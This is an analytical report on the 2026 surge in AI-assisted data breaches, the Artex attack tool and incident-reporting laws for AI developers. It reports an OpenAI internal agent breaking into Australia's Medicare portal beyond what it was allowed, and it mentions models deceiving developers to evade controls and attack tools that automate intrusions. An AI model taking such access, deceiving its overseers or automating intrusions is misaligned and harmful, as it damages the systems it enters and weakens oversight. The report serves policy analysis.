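Reports of the largest breaches suggest that publicity alone does not explain the increase. The commission received 22 reports of breaches affecting over a million people in the first sixteen days of October, compared with 19 in the previous six months. A company that lost a million customers' data would very likely have reported it in the spring too. But some of the 22 may be duplicate reports of the same breach from a supplier and its client.

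Tokyo Shoko Research, a business data company, separately counts the leaks that listed companies and their subsidiaries announce publicly. It found a record number for January to October, according to ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026). This makes it less likely that a change in filing with the commission is the whole explanation, although the same publicity could also have prompted public announcements.

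The commission's daily counts would help show whether the warnings caused the jump. If reports were already arriving at 50 a day before 6 October, the warnings cannot have caused it.

### What connects the rise to AI

The commission's table has no column for AI use. *Double Trouble* reports that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools, but it does not say who holds that view. Evidence of AI use has to come from people who examined the attacks.

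In August 2026, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub released Artex, a program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Greig (2026) explains in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that a user describes a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them with little further help. Artex works with almost any AI model.

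On 19 October the Japanese security company GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae announced that it had found Artex on servers used to attack Japanese companies. According to EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026), GMO linked about 20 targets to one system and identified six more systems that used AI. eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) also reports that investigators identified eight companies that had disclosed breaches in September or October.

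This is strong evidence that attackers used AI in some of these break-ins, but weak evidence about how many. Eight companies are about 1% of 830. If each of the other six systems had also attacked 20 targets, the total would be about 140, and probably not all of those lost data. GMO may not have found all the attackers' servers, so the real number may be far higher.

The National Cybersecurity Office judged it "highly likely" that attackers were using AI to examine targets and break in. Its summary cites exhaustive scanning and quick theft, but ordinary software can do both. The judgment is therefore less persuasive than GMO's discovery of the tool itself, unless the office had unpublished evidence.

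Searches for attackers' servers produce larger numbers. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that a Japan-led investigation found around 1,000 servers probably used for AI-driven attacks since October. JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response centre, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most hosted tools such as Artex. Attackers can use one server against many companies, or fail against all of them, so these numbers can't be converted into a share of the 830 reports.

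The timing only partly supports AI as the cause. Reports had already risen from 185 in June to 212 in July, before the release of Artex, and the big jump came in October, two months after the release. Attackers may have used other AI tools in July, or the early growth may have been unrelated to AI. The sudden jump in October is consistent with the spread of a free tool that unskilled attackers could run, but also with a supplier breach or a week of government warnings.

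AI very probably accounts for a substantial part of the rise, but nobody has published enough to tell whether that part is a fifth or four fifths.

### Who warned, and on what evidence

General warnings came before any of these figures. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI could transform cyber operations within months. In July Nobuo Miwa, who runs the Tokyo security company S&J, said that AI-driven attacks had increased in recent months, according to Jiji Press' *Cyberattacks Becoming Faster with AI*. His remark was the earliest of these statements that an increase had already happened.

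On 21 September, Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, predicted that AI would help attackers more than defenders. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. That was still the case on 3 November, when the agency's head warned of an "unprecedented rise" to come, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026).

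Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency may have recognised only later that the rise began in September. Both statements could also be true if more attackers had begun using AI while the total number of attacks barely changed. The NCSC cited incident reports from organisations in several sectors but gave no count.

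In its first alert on Artex, on 13 November, the FBI dated malicious use to August at the latest. The alert drew partly on private research, including a scan by the security company Censys that found more than 1,600 Artex control panels open to the internet. An exposed panel shows only that somebody, possibly a researcher, installed the program. ThreatRoundup's *AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) gives a count of 8,427 panels visible at some point between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after Artex's developer withdrew it from GitHub in October, so copies evidently kept spreading.

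On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning to AI-enabled attacks in general. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the US administration's new name for AI, describes campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. It cites reports to the FBI and the bureau's own investigations, again without a count.

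| Date, 2026 | Warning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July | Head of S&J: AI-driven attacks have increased | Experience at a security company |
| 21 September | NCSC official: attackers will gain more from AI than defenders | Forecast |
| 6–9 October | Japanese government and privacy commission: large leaks, check your systems | Breaches that companies had reported or announced |
| 19 October | GMO: attackers used Artex against Japanese companies | Examination of attackers' servers |
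| 26 October | Japan's cybersecurity office: attackers very likely used AI | Pattern of the attacks |
| Late October | Japan's privacy commission: 830 reports in 16 days | Mandatory notifications |
| 13 November | FBI: criminals and states are using Artex | Investigations, company research, an internet scan |
| 15 November | Japan-led investigation: about 1,000 suspect servers | Tracking of servers |
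| 24 November | NCSC: "a marked rise" since September | Incident reports from organisations, no count |
| 5 December | FBI: AI-enabled campaigns across several sectors | Reports to the FBI and its investigations, no count |

The commission received 303 mandatory notifications in September, 77% above the spring's monthly average, before GMO, the FBI or the NCSC had announced an increase. But it did not publish monthly figures until the end of October. Its alert of 7 October may have drawn on the notifications, although newspaper stories about millions of leaked records would have been enough to prompt it.

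When the commission decided to publish, it released its figures within about two weeks of the last report it counted. If it had published every month with the same delay, the August figure would have come out in mid-September and the September figure in mid-October. The August figure was 37% above the spring average, so it might have prompted questions a few weeks before the government's warnings began.

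The notifications alone were not enough to identify the cause. The connection to AI came from Miwa's remark, GMO's examination of servers and the security companies' research.

Attackers also made that connection unusually easy to draw. The NCSC found that tools like Artex generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, and the FBI noted that the word "artex" may appear in the label a program sends with each web request. A victim could search its logs for the word. Attackers can change the label, though, and the NCSC expects that later tools may be less conspicuous.

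Publicity could also lead victims to blame AI wrongly. The FBI's November alert came out during several days of outages at Microsoft, the US aviation authority and large banks. Officials did not link any of the outages to Artex (Stanton 2026, *What is ARTEX?*), but a company that lost its systems that week might well have suspected Artex.

### Whether other countries' notifications show the rise

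As of early December, regulators in Britain, Australia and the EU do not appear to have published breach statistics covering October. Britain's privacy regulator publishes quarterly. Australia's publishes every six months, so its figures for the second half of 2026 should appear in 2027. Those figures could include breaches with no human attacker, such as an OpenAI agent's entry into a government health portal. EU companies notify their national regulators, which keep separate counts.

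The NCSC's statement is therefore the main evidence for Britain. In the best-known EU case, attackers reportedly used Artex to compromise the European Commission in October. Neither the statement nor this single case provides a rate to compare with Japan's.

South Korea has a similar system and a similar problem. By late November, its breach notifications for 2026 were more than twice the total for 2025, Yoo (2026) reported in *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어* for the newspaper Busan Ilbo. This annual comparison doesn't show whether the growth came in the autumn. The FBI's November alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), provides separate evidence of AI-assisted theft in South Korea. It describes Artex attacks on financial institutions there that exposed the data of about 67,000 people.

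Shared suppliers will complicate any comparison. According to the same alert, an attack through ConnectWise, which sells IT management software, led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. On 16 November, hackers used a flaw in the website service Optimizely to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations, Stanton reported. A country where many companies used either service could have a surge in notifications that its neighbours did not, even if attackers were equally active in all of them.

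A change in the law could also make European breach counts hard to compare over time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting notification to breaches that pose a high risk to people and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. If that change took effect, Europe's published count could fall even while AI-assisted attacks were growing.

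## Laws that require AI developers to report incidents

AI companies can often look up what an attacker asked their models to do, while banks, hospitals and privacy regulators usually can't. Three laws require some AI companies to report incidents to a government: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act.

Every report under these laws concerns AI, so reports don't need a label saying that AI was involved, but the recipient still has to separate misuse from malfunctions. The bigger problem is that the laws mostly cover severe harm that has already happened, so very little AI misuse has to be reported.

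### The EU's two reporting duties

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping to run water or power supplies. Article 73 requires a high-risk system's provider, usually its developer, to report serious incidents to the authority that oversees such products in the country where the incident occurred. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

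- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm, or probably did. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an official page with the current text, also sets deadlines. The provider must report within two days at the latest if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states), within ten days if someone died, and within fifteen days in other cases. These periods start when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The provider can file an incomplete report first and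 finish it later. National authorities must immediately report every serious incident to the Commission, so one body should end up with all the reports.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning first among the aims of this duty, explaining that reports should help authorities spot harmful patterns early. But the draft would exclude many cases of misuse. The duty would cover incidents in which people used the system for its intended purpose or in a "reasonably foreseeable" wrong way, but not those that result from "wrong, unexpected use".

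The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Criminal use of some AI tools is easy to foresee, so a regulator could insist on a report, but a provider could reply that a crime is plainly wrong use. The Commission's final guidance, due by August 2025, might settle this, but a year later Latvia's central bank still listed it as a draft.

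A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires their providers to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The article does not set a deadline in days, but a code of practice does, and companies can follow the code to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

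act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, lists the code's deadlines. They match those in Article 73, with an extra limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

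The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the evidence that the model was involved. The company must later add an analysis of the cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that someone got around. In a misuse case, those inputs would often be the criminal's own requests. None of the forms that banks, online platforms or hacked companies fill in requires anything as useful for understanding how someone misused an AI. The company must also include any connected patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses.

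A company may not know that its model contributed to a crime, because the harm happens elsewhere. The code partly addresses this. Signatories must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents to them, according to *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

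### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), explains that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, were postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, were postponed to 2 August 2028.

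Article 73 is in a chapter that has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules, which are in a different chapter, include the ones that determine which systems are high-risk. On a literal reading, providers of high-risk systems already have to report serious incidents, but no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The first mandatory Article 73 reports are therefore unlikely before December 2027. There may be few even then because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by that date have to meet the postponed requirements only if someone substantially modifies them.

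The amendment did not change the reporting duty for developers of the most capable models. That duty has applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It is currently the only incident reporting duty in the Act that matters for most kinds of AI misuse.

The amendment made two other changes that could eventually help. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority, which should make patterns across countries easier to see. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has no incident-reporting requirement of its own, but national authorities must tell the Commission each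 year about the use of banned practices. Those annual reports could become an official record of AI tools for making abuse images, though the article that mandates them does not require the Commission to publish them.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have started to. Its findings mention both malicious uses and malfunctions, and give AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as examples. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

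- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

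Most misuse could qualify as a reportable incident only under the category of harm from a catastrophic risk, whose criteria are hard to meet. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft or extortion "with no meaningful human oversight".

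The $1 billion threshold is far above the losses from ordinary crime. The frauds behind the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025 caused losses of nearly $893 million, which would have been too low even if a single gang had committed them all in one operation. It would take 40 frauds the size of Arup's to exceed the threshold. The requirement about human oversight excludes even more cases, because a fraudster who directs the AI is overseeing it.

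A lawyer might argue that smaller harm also counts if it came from a much larger risk, for example when an autonomous attack that could have killed hundreds injures one person, and the definition doesn't clearly rule this out. A cautious company might file a report in such a case, but the most natural reading is that a risk of more than 50 casualties has "materialised" only when there are more than 50.

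A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with the company's internal use of a model. The report doesn't have to state whether a user misused the model, although the description would probably make that clear in a case this serious. It also doesn't have to include the prompts, the safeguards that failed or the name of the model. The EU's code requires much more on these points.

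Members of the public can also file reports through a state portal, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. These reports could reveal harm that a company's own systems miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But Cal OES must review developers' reports and may ignore those from the public. A fraud victim would also have to know that a frontier model was involved and that the fraud was one of the four kinds of incident.

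The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public will see only a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. The law's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, requires these summaries from 1 January 2027. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are only a few developers and probably very few incidents, that exclusion could cover most of what an outsider would want to know.

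The yearly schedule also delays public information about incidents. If a developer discovers an incident on 5 January 2027 and reports it by 20 January, the next summary is not due until January 2028. The office can warn other agencies much sooner, so the delay mostly affects researchers, companies and the public.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, which it did in early 2026. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final law uses California's four-part definition almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

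The main difference is the deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, gives it as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. New York also has the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Most developers will presumably write one report for both states and file it by the earlier deadline, so California may receive its reports within three days too.

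According to the amendment's text on the New York State Senate website, the reports go to a new office in the state Department of Financial Services, which will charge large developers for its costs. The office may therefore have fewer staffing problems than CISA. New York requires the same four elements as California and also keeps the reports confidential. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2028. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

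Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which the governor wrote that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. This is sensible because the developer can't see what people do with a copy on their own computers, but it means that reports on the hardest cases to investigate could contain very little.

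### Four invented cases

Suppose four things happen in early 2027, when New York's law applies but the EU's postponed rules do not. A gang uses a small company's voice-cloning service to imitate people's relatives on the phone, and takes €6 million from 400 victims in four countries. Someone uses a leading chatbot to write 200,000 phishing emails in a month, and 3,000 people give away their passwords. An attacker uses the same chatbot to write malware and plan a break-in at a hospital, which cancels operations for a week before restoring its records from backups. Two patients stay in hospital longer as a result. A user spends several days trying to get the chatbot to help make a biological weapon, but it refuses and the company closes the account.

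All three laws cover the company behind the chatbot, and the company has signed the EU's code. The table gives the most likely result for each case.

| Case | EU: must the AI company report? | California and New York: must it report? | Who else may have to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud ring | No | No | Banks that find the payments suspicious |
| Month of AI-written phishing | Very unlikely | No | Organisations that lose personal data because of the stolen passwords |
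| Intrusion at a hospital | Probably, to the AI Office within 5 days | No | The hospital |
| Blocked attempt at a biological weapon | No | No | Probably nobody |

The voice-cloning company has no duty to report the fraud because its service isn't a high-risk system and its model is too small for the other rules. A leading company would probably have no duty either if the gang had used its model. The Commission's draft guidance describes serious property damage in terms of lost usability and repair costs, which fits a wrecked machine better than stolen savings. The guidance covers only high-risk systems, but it is the closest official interpretation available. In the United States, the loss would be less than 1% of the threshold, and people, rather than an AI model, ran the fraud.

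In the phishing case, the AI company could easily count the emails its chatbot wrote, but it would not know how many people fell for them. A lawyer could argue that stealing thousands of passwords interferes with the fundamental right to data protection. But the Act refers to a breach of obligations under EU law, and the draft guidance would count only breaches that interfere with such rights significantly and on a large scale. The company would most likely close the account without filing a report.

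The hospital intrusion is the only one of the four that probably leads to a report. The draft guidance counts a prolonged hospital stay as serious harm to health, which gives the company 15 days to report it, but the code's five-day limit for cyberattacks seems to apply as well. If a patient died, the ten-day limit would also apply. If the hospital could not recover its records, the disruption might count as irreversible, and the company would have two days.

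These deadlines start only once the company knows about the incident, which could take months because someone first has to connect the attacker's account with the break-in. California and New York would not require a report even if a patient died, because the number of casualties would be too low and a person was directing the attack.

The blocked weapon attempt would worry a security official most, and it is the case the AI company knows most about. But nobody was harmed, so it does not count as a serious incident in Europe. It doesn't meet California's definition either, because the exception for deception covers models that deceive their developers, not people who try to trick a model. Under the EU's code, the attempt would appear in a report only if the company later linked it to an incident that caused serious harm. The company may choose to tell the police, as some developers do with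 other kinds of misuse.

If the user had succeeded, and the weapon had seriously injured 60 people, the company would have to report it under all three laws. It would have up to 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, and 15 days in the EU if nobody had died, or sooner if the attack was still dangerous. But the authorities would already know about the attack, so the report could only add that a particular model had helped. That would be important for preventing the next attack but too late to warn of this one.

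### For and against narrow definitions

The main argument for narrow definitions is that someone has to read the reports. The Commission's draft guidance describes the focus on serious incidents as a filter that keeps authorities from receiving information on many events that need no action. FinCEN's unread bank reports and Amazon's unusable reports to NCMEC are examples of what the Commission wants to avoid. An office that gets five reports a year can study each one and call the company with questions.

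Narrow definitions are also easier to apply. A company can usually establish that someone died, but it is much harder to tell whether a user who asked about a virus was a terrorist, a student or a novelist. If the law required reports of suspicious attempts and fined companies only for the ones they missed, companies would probably report everything that looked odd, as banks do. They would then send the government many private conversations, mostly from people who had done nothing wrong. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies.

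These are good reasons not to require a report for every phishing email, but weaker reasons to leave out serious attempts that fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year make a serious attempt to get an AI's help with a weapon, and one attempt in 1,000 ends in mass harm. An authority that receives reports only of the harm should expect 0.1 reports a year, so it has about a 90% chance of receiving none in a given year. If the number of attempts doubled to 200, that chance would still be 82%. An authority that received reports of the attempts would see the number rise from 100 to 200.

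Other industries where accidents can be catastrophic collect reports of near misses for this reason. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no widely adopted system does so for AI. They also list the boundary between a near miss and an incident as an open problem, and a law that covered near misses would have to define that boundary.

A law can define reportable incidents narrowly by requiring that the potential harm be severe, or that the harm has already happened. Requiring severity keeps the number of reports down, but requiring that harm has happened removes the early warning. California's definition suggests that lawmakers could have required severity alone, since a model that deceives its developer can be reportable before anyone is hurt. The legislature did not extend this to people's attempts to misuse a model that have not caused harm.

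Severity thresholds miss misuse that does a little harm to many people. The laws count harm from a single incident, but a fraud ring with 400 victims could count as one incident or 400. Sidhu and colleagues ask how to count the harm when one model affects many people through separate uses, and none of the three laws gives a clear rule. Together, the largest AI-assisted frauds may do more damage than a reportable disaster while each stays well below the threshold.

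For fraud and phishing, regular totals of the accounts a company closed, with the reasons, would be a better remedy than a report for every case. None of the three laws requires such totals. California and New York do require large developers to send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, but these cover only risks from the companies' own internal use of their models.

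### What developers have filed, and federal rules

No government or company appears to have announced a report filed under any of these laws, but some may have been filed, since California keeps its reports confidential. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a state register, listed no summary as filed, but the first was not due until January 2027. A total of zero in that summary would be weak evidence that AI misuse is rare, because the total could be zero even in a year when criminals used frontier models for fraud every day.

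Penalties may encourage companies to file incident reports. In California, they can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The attorney general would have to learn of an unreported incident before seeking a penalty. An employee might disclose it, since the law also protects whistleblowers.

Industry disagreed about whether states should make these rules. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported in 2025 that OpenAI and business groups opposed the California bill and wanted a national policy. Anthropic also preferred federal rules but argued that AI was advancing too fast to wait for them. OpenAI has since changed its position, and in 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law.

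A national reporting duty for AI developers does not appear to exist yet. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 as a set of voluntary commitments. The Trump administration has been promoting a single federal law to replace separate state ones, according to Wiley's note on the RAISE Act. Depending on its terms, such a law could increase, reduce or end developers' reporting duties.

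Federal rules could also change which reports the states receive without overriding their laws. California's emergency office may accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's, even if that standard doesn't require any report to California. A developer that chose to follow it could stop sending incident reports to the state, and California's yearly summary could shrink even if the number of incidents stayed the same. New York's law prevents this by requiring developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it.

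## What AI companies see and whom they tell

AI companies learn of much more misuse than these laws require them to report. A fraudster who wants a chatbot to write a phone script has to ask for it before making the call, so the company may have evidence before there is a victim. It also has the account's email address, times of use and earlier conversations, and perhaps a payment card. Staff who find one suspicious request can read the account's other requests and look for more accounts that use the same card.

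The company can still struggle to recognise a crime, because a fraudster's request for a polite email about an overdue invoice looks the same as an accountant's.

### From a flagged message to a closed account

Companies usually check conversations in several passes, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Filters and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "violent threat") screen requests and answers as people use the service. Slower classifiers then recheck what the first ones flagged, and other software periodically searches stored logs for problems the quick checks missed. Human reviewers have to sort real cases from false alarms.

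A company may flag a threat within seconds but need weeks to notice that forty accounts are writing variations on one romance scam. Alerts also take up reviewers' time, so a company that can't keep up may make its classifiers less sensitive. If it then doubled its reviewing staff, it would probably close more accounts for misuse even if its users behaved as before.

When AI companies find misuse, they often close the account and take no further action. US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but they can ban users for most other misuse without telling anyone outside the company.

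### What the company misses

The company rarely sees what happens after the conversation. It can count the messages its chatbot wrote for a fraudster, but not the people who paid. It may also see only part of the preparation, since the fraudster can write the script with one service, clone a voice with another and translate the result with a third. Each company would see only a fragment that looks fairly innocent. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an incident can be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and apps built on a model, so nobody has them all.

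Openly released models are the largest gap, as they are for the CyberTipline, because developers have no accounts or logs to check when people run private copies. Artex, the attack program used in the autumn 2026 break-ins, works with almost any model, so an attacker can switch to a private copy without changing tools.

If criminals shift towards private copies of AI models, published figures could fall even as misuse rises. In an invented example, criminals misuse AI 1,000 times in one year and 1,200 times in the next, but the share involving models that companies run themselves drops from 90% to 60%. The companies could then see at most 900 cases in the first year and 720 in the second, a 20% fall while misuse rose 20%.

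Outsiders can't easily check AI companies' conclusions. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an AI agent's written reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request.

### Threat reports from the companies

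OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish accounts of misuse they have found. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It counted roughly thirty targets and a small number of break-ins. Over about ten days, it investigated, banned accounts, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It told the public on 13 November.

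Google took longer to publish one case. In early June 2025, its threat researchers found experimental malware, which they called PROMPTFLUX, that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code. Google disabled the assets involved and published the case on 5 November, but its account of the malware includes no mention of an earlier warning to anyone outside the company. The same publication listed five families of malware that used AI models.

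In its October 2025 report, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That is about two a month, but a network may be a handful of scammers or a government's propaganda operation.

Each of these reports can warn people about a method, as the complaint about the Arup fraud did. But together they don't form a series, because the companies choose which cases to publish and when, and some count targets while others count malware families or networks. The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied at Anthropic are closer to usable data because they cover a full year and a single kind of misuse, though they leave out the cases Anthropic couldn't classify. A company could turn its bans into a series by publishing every quarter how many accounts it closed for each reason, how many it reviewed, and when it changed its classifiers.

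### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

The best-documented delay in disclosure involved an AI system that misbehaved without anyone misusing it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

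Someone at OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into the portal, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

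| Stage | Dates in 2026, Australian time | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 1 |
| First reading to the prime minister's office | 11 to 19 September | 8 |

OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days. For the first 54, as far as the documents show, nobody there had noticed the break-in. The company found it while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It then waited another four weeks because it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of statements and press coverage on the blog Bot Mutiny. OpenAI has since accepted that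 it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The government lost time as well. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff checked it once a day. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September. OpenAI's original email had offered a briefing, but the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny.

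A legal deadline would have removed only some of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of discovery, as California's law requires for critical safety incidents, the email would have been due by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it came. But California's definition would not have covered a break-in that hurt nobody, and a deadline that runs from discovery could not have shortened the first 54 days.

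It is hard to say whether a company would report a customer's misuse faster. OpenAI owned this agent, had its logs and had no customer's privacy to weigh, which should have made disclosure easier. But companies screen customers' conversations as they happen, whereas OpenAI found this break-in only by reviewing old runs. A company would therefore probably detect a customer's misuse sooner, but could well take longer to disclose it.

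In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and promised to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A large retrospective review can produce a cluster like this, so the dates don't show that agents behaved worse in those months.

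### The account OpenAI closed in June 2025

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, including five students at the local secondary school, and wounded others before killing herself. Months earlier, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account for breaking its rules but had not told the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what the company had known. Its automated system detected the shooter's account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police because the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account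 and reported it to them.

The classifier flagged the case and people reviewed it, but nobody passed the warning on for about eight months. The reviewers had to predict violence from the conversations alone, without access to what the police, a school or a family might have known about the person, and the police did not know about the conversations.

OpenAI's threshold also seems to have been strict. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria it would have referred the account. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, asked OpenAI when it had made those changes and got no answer. If OpenAI made them before the shooting, it did not apply the looser criteria to accounts it had already closed.

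The conversations are still in dispute. In September, Mother Jones reported alleged exchanges in which ChatGPT described the effect of a gun attack in a classroom (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026). British Columbia sued OpenAI in California that month, asserting that one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police, could have prevented the shooting (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). That depends on what the police would have done with the call. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the shooter's chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

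### What has changed since the shooting

OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds of its automated systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, complained that the company had given no detailed plan for this, Global News reported. He later said that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases under its new criteria and pass any that qualified to the RCMP. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this when BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, asked about it. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report on them, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

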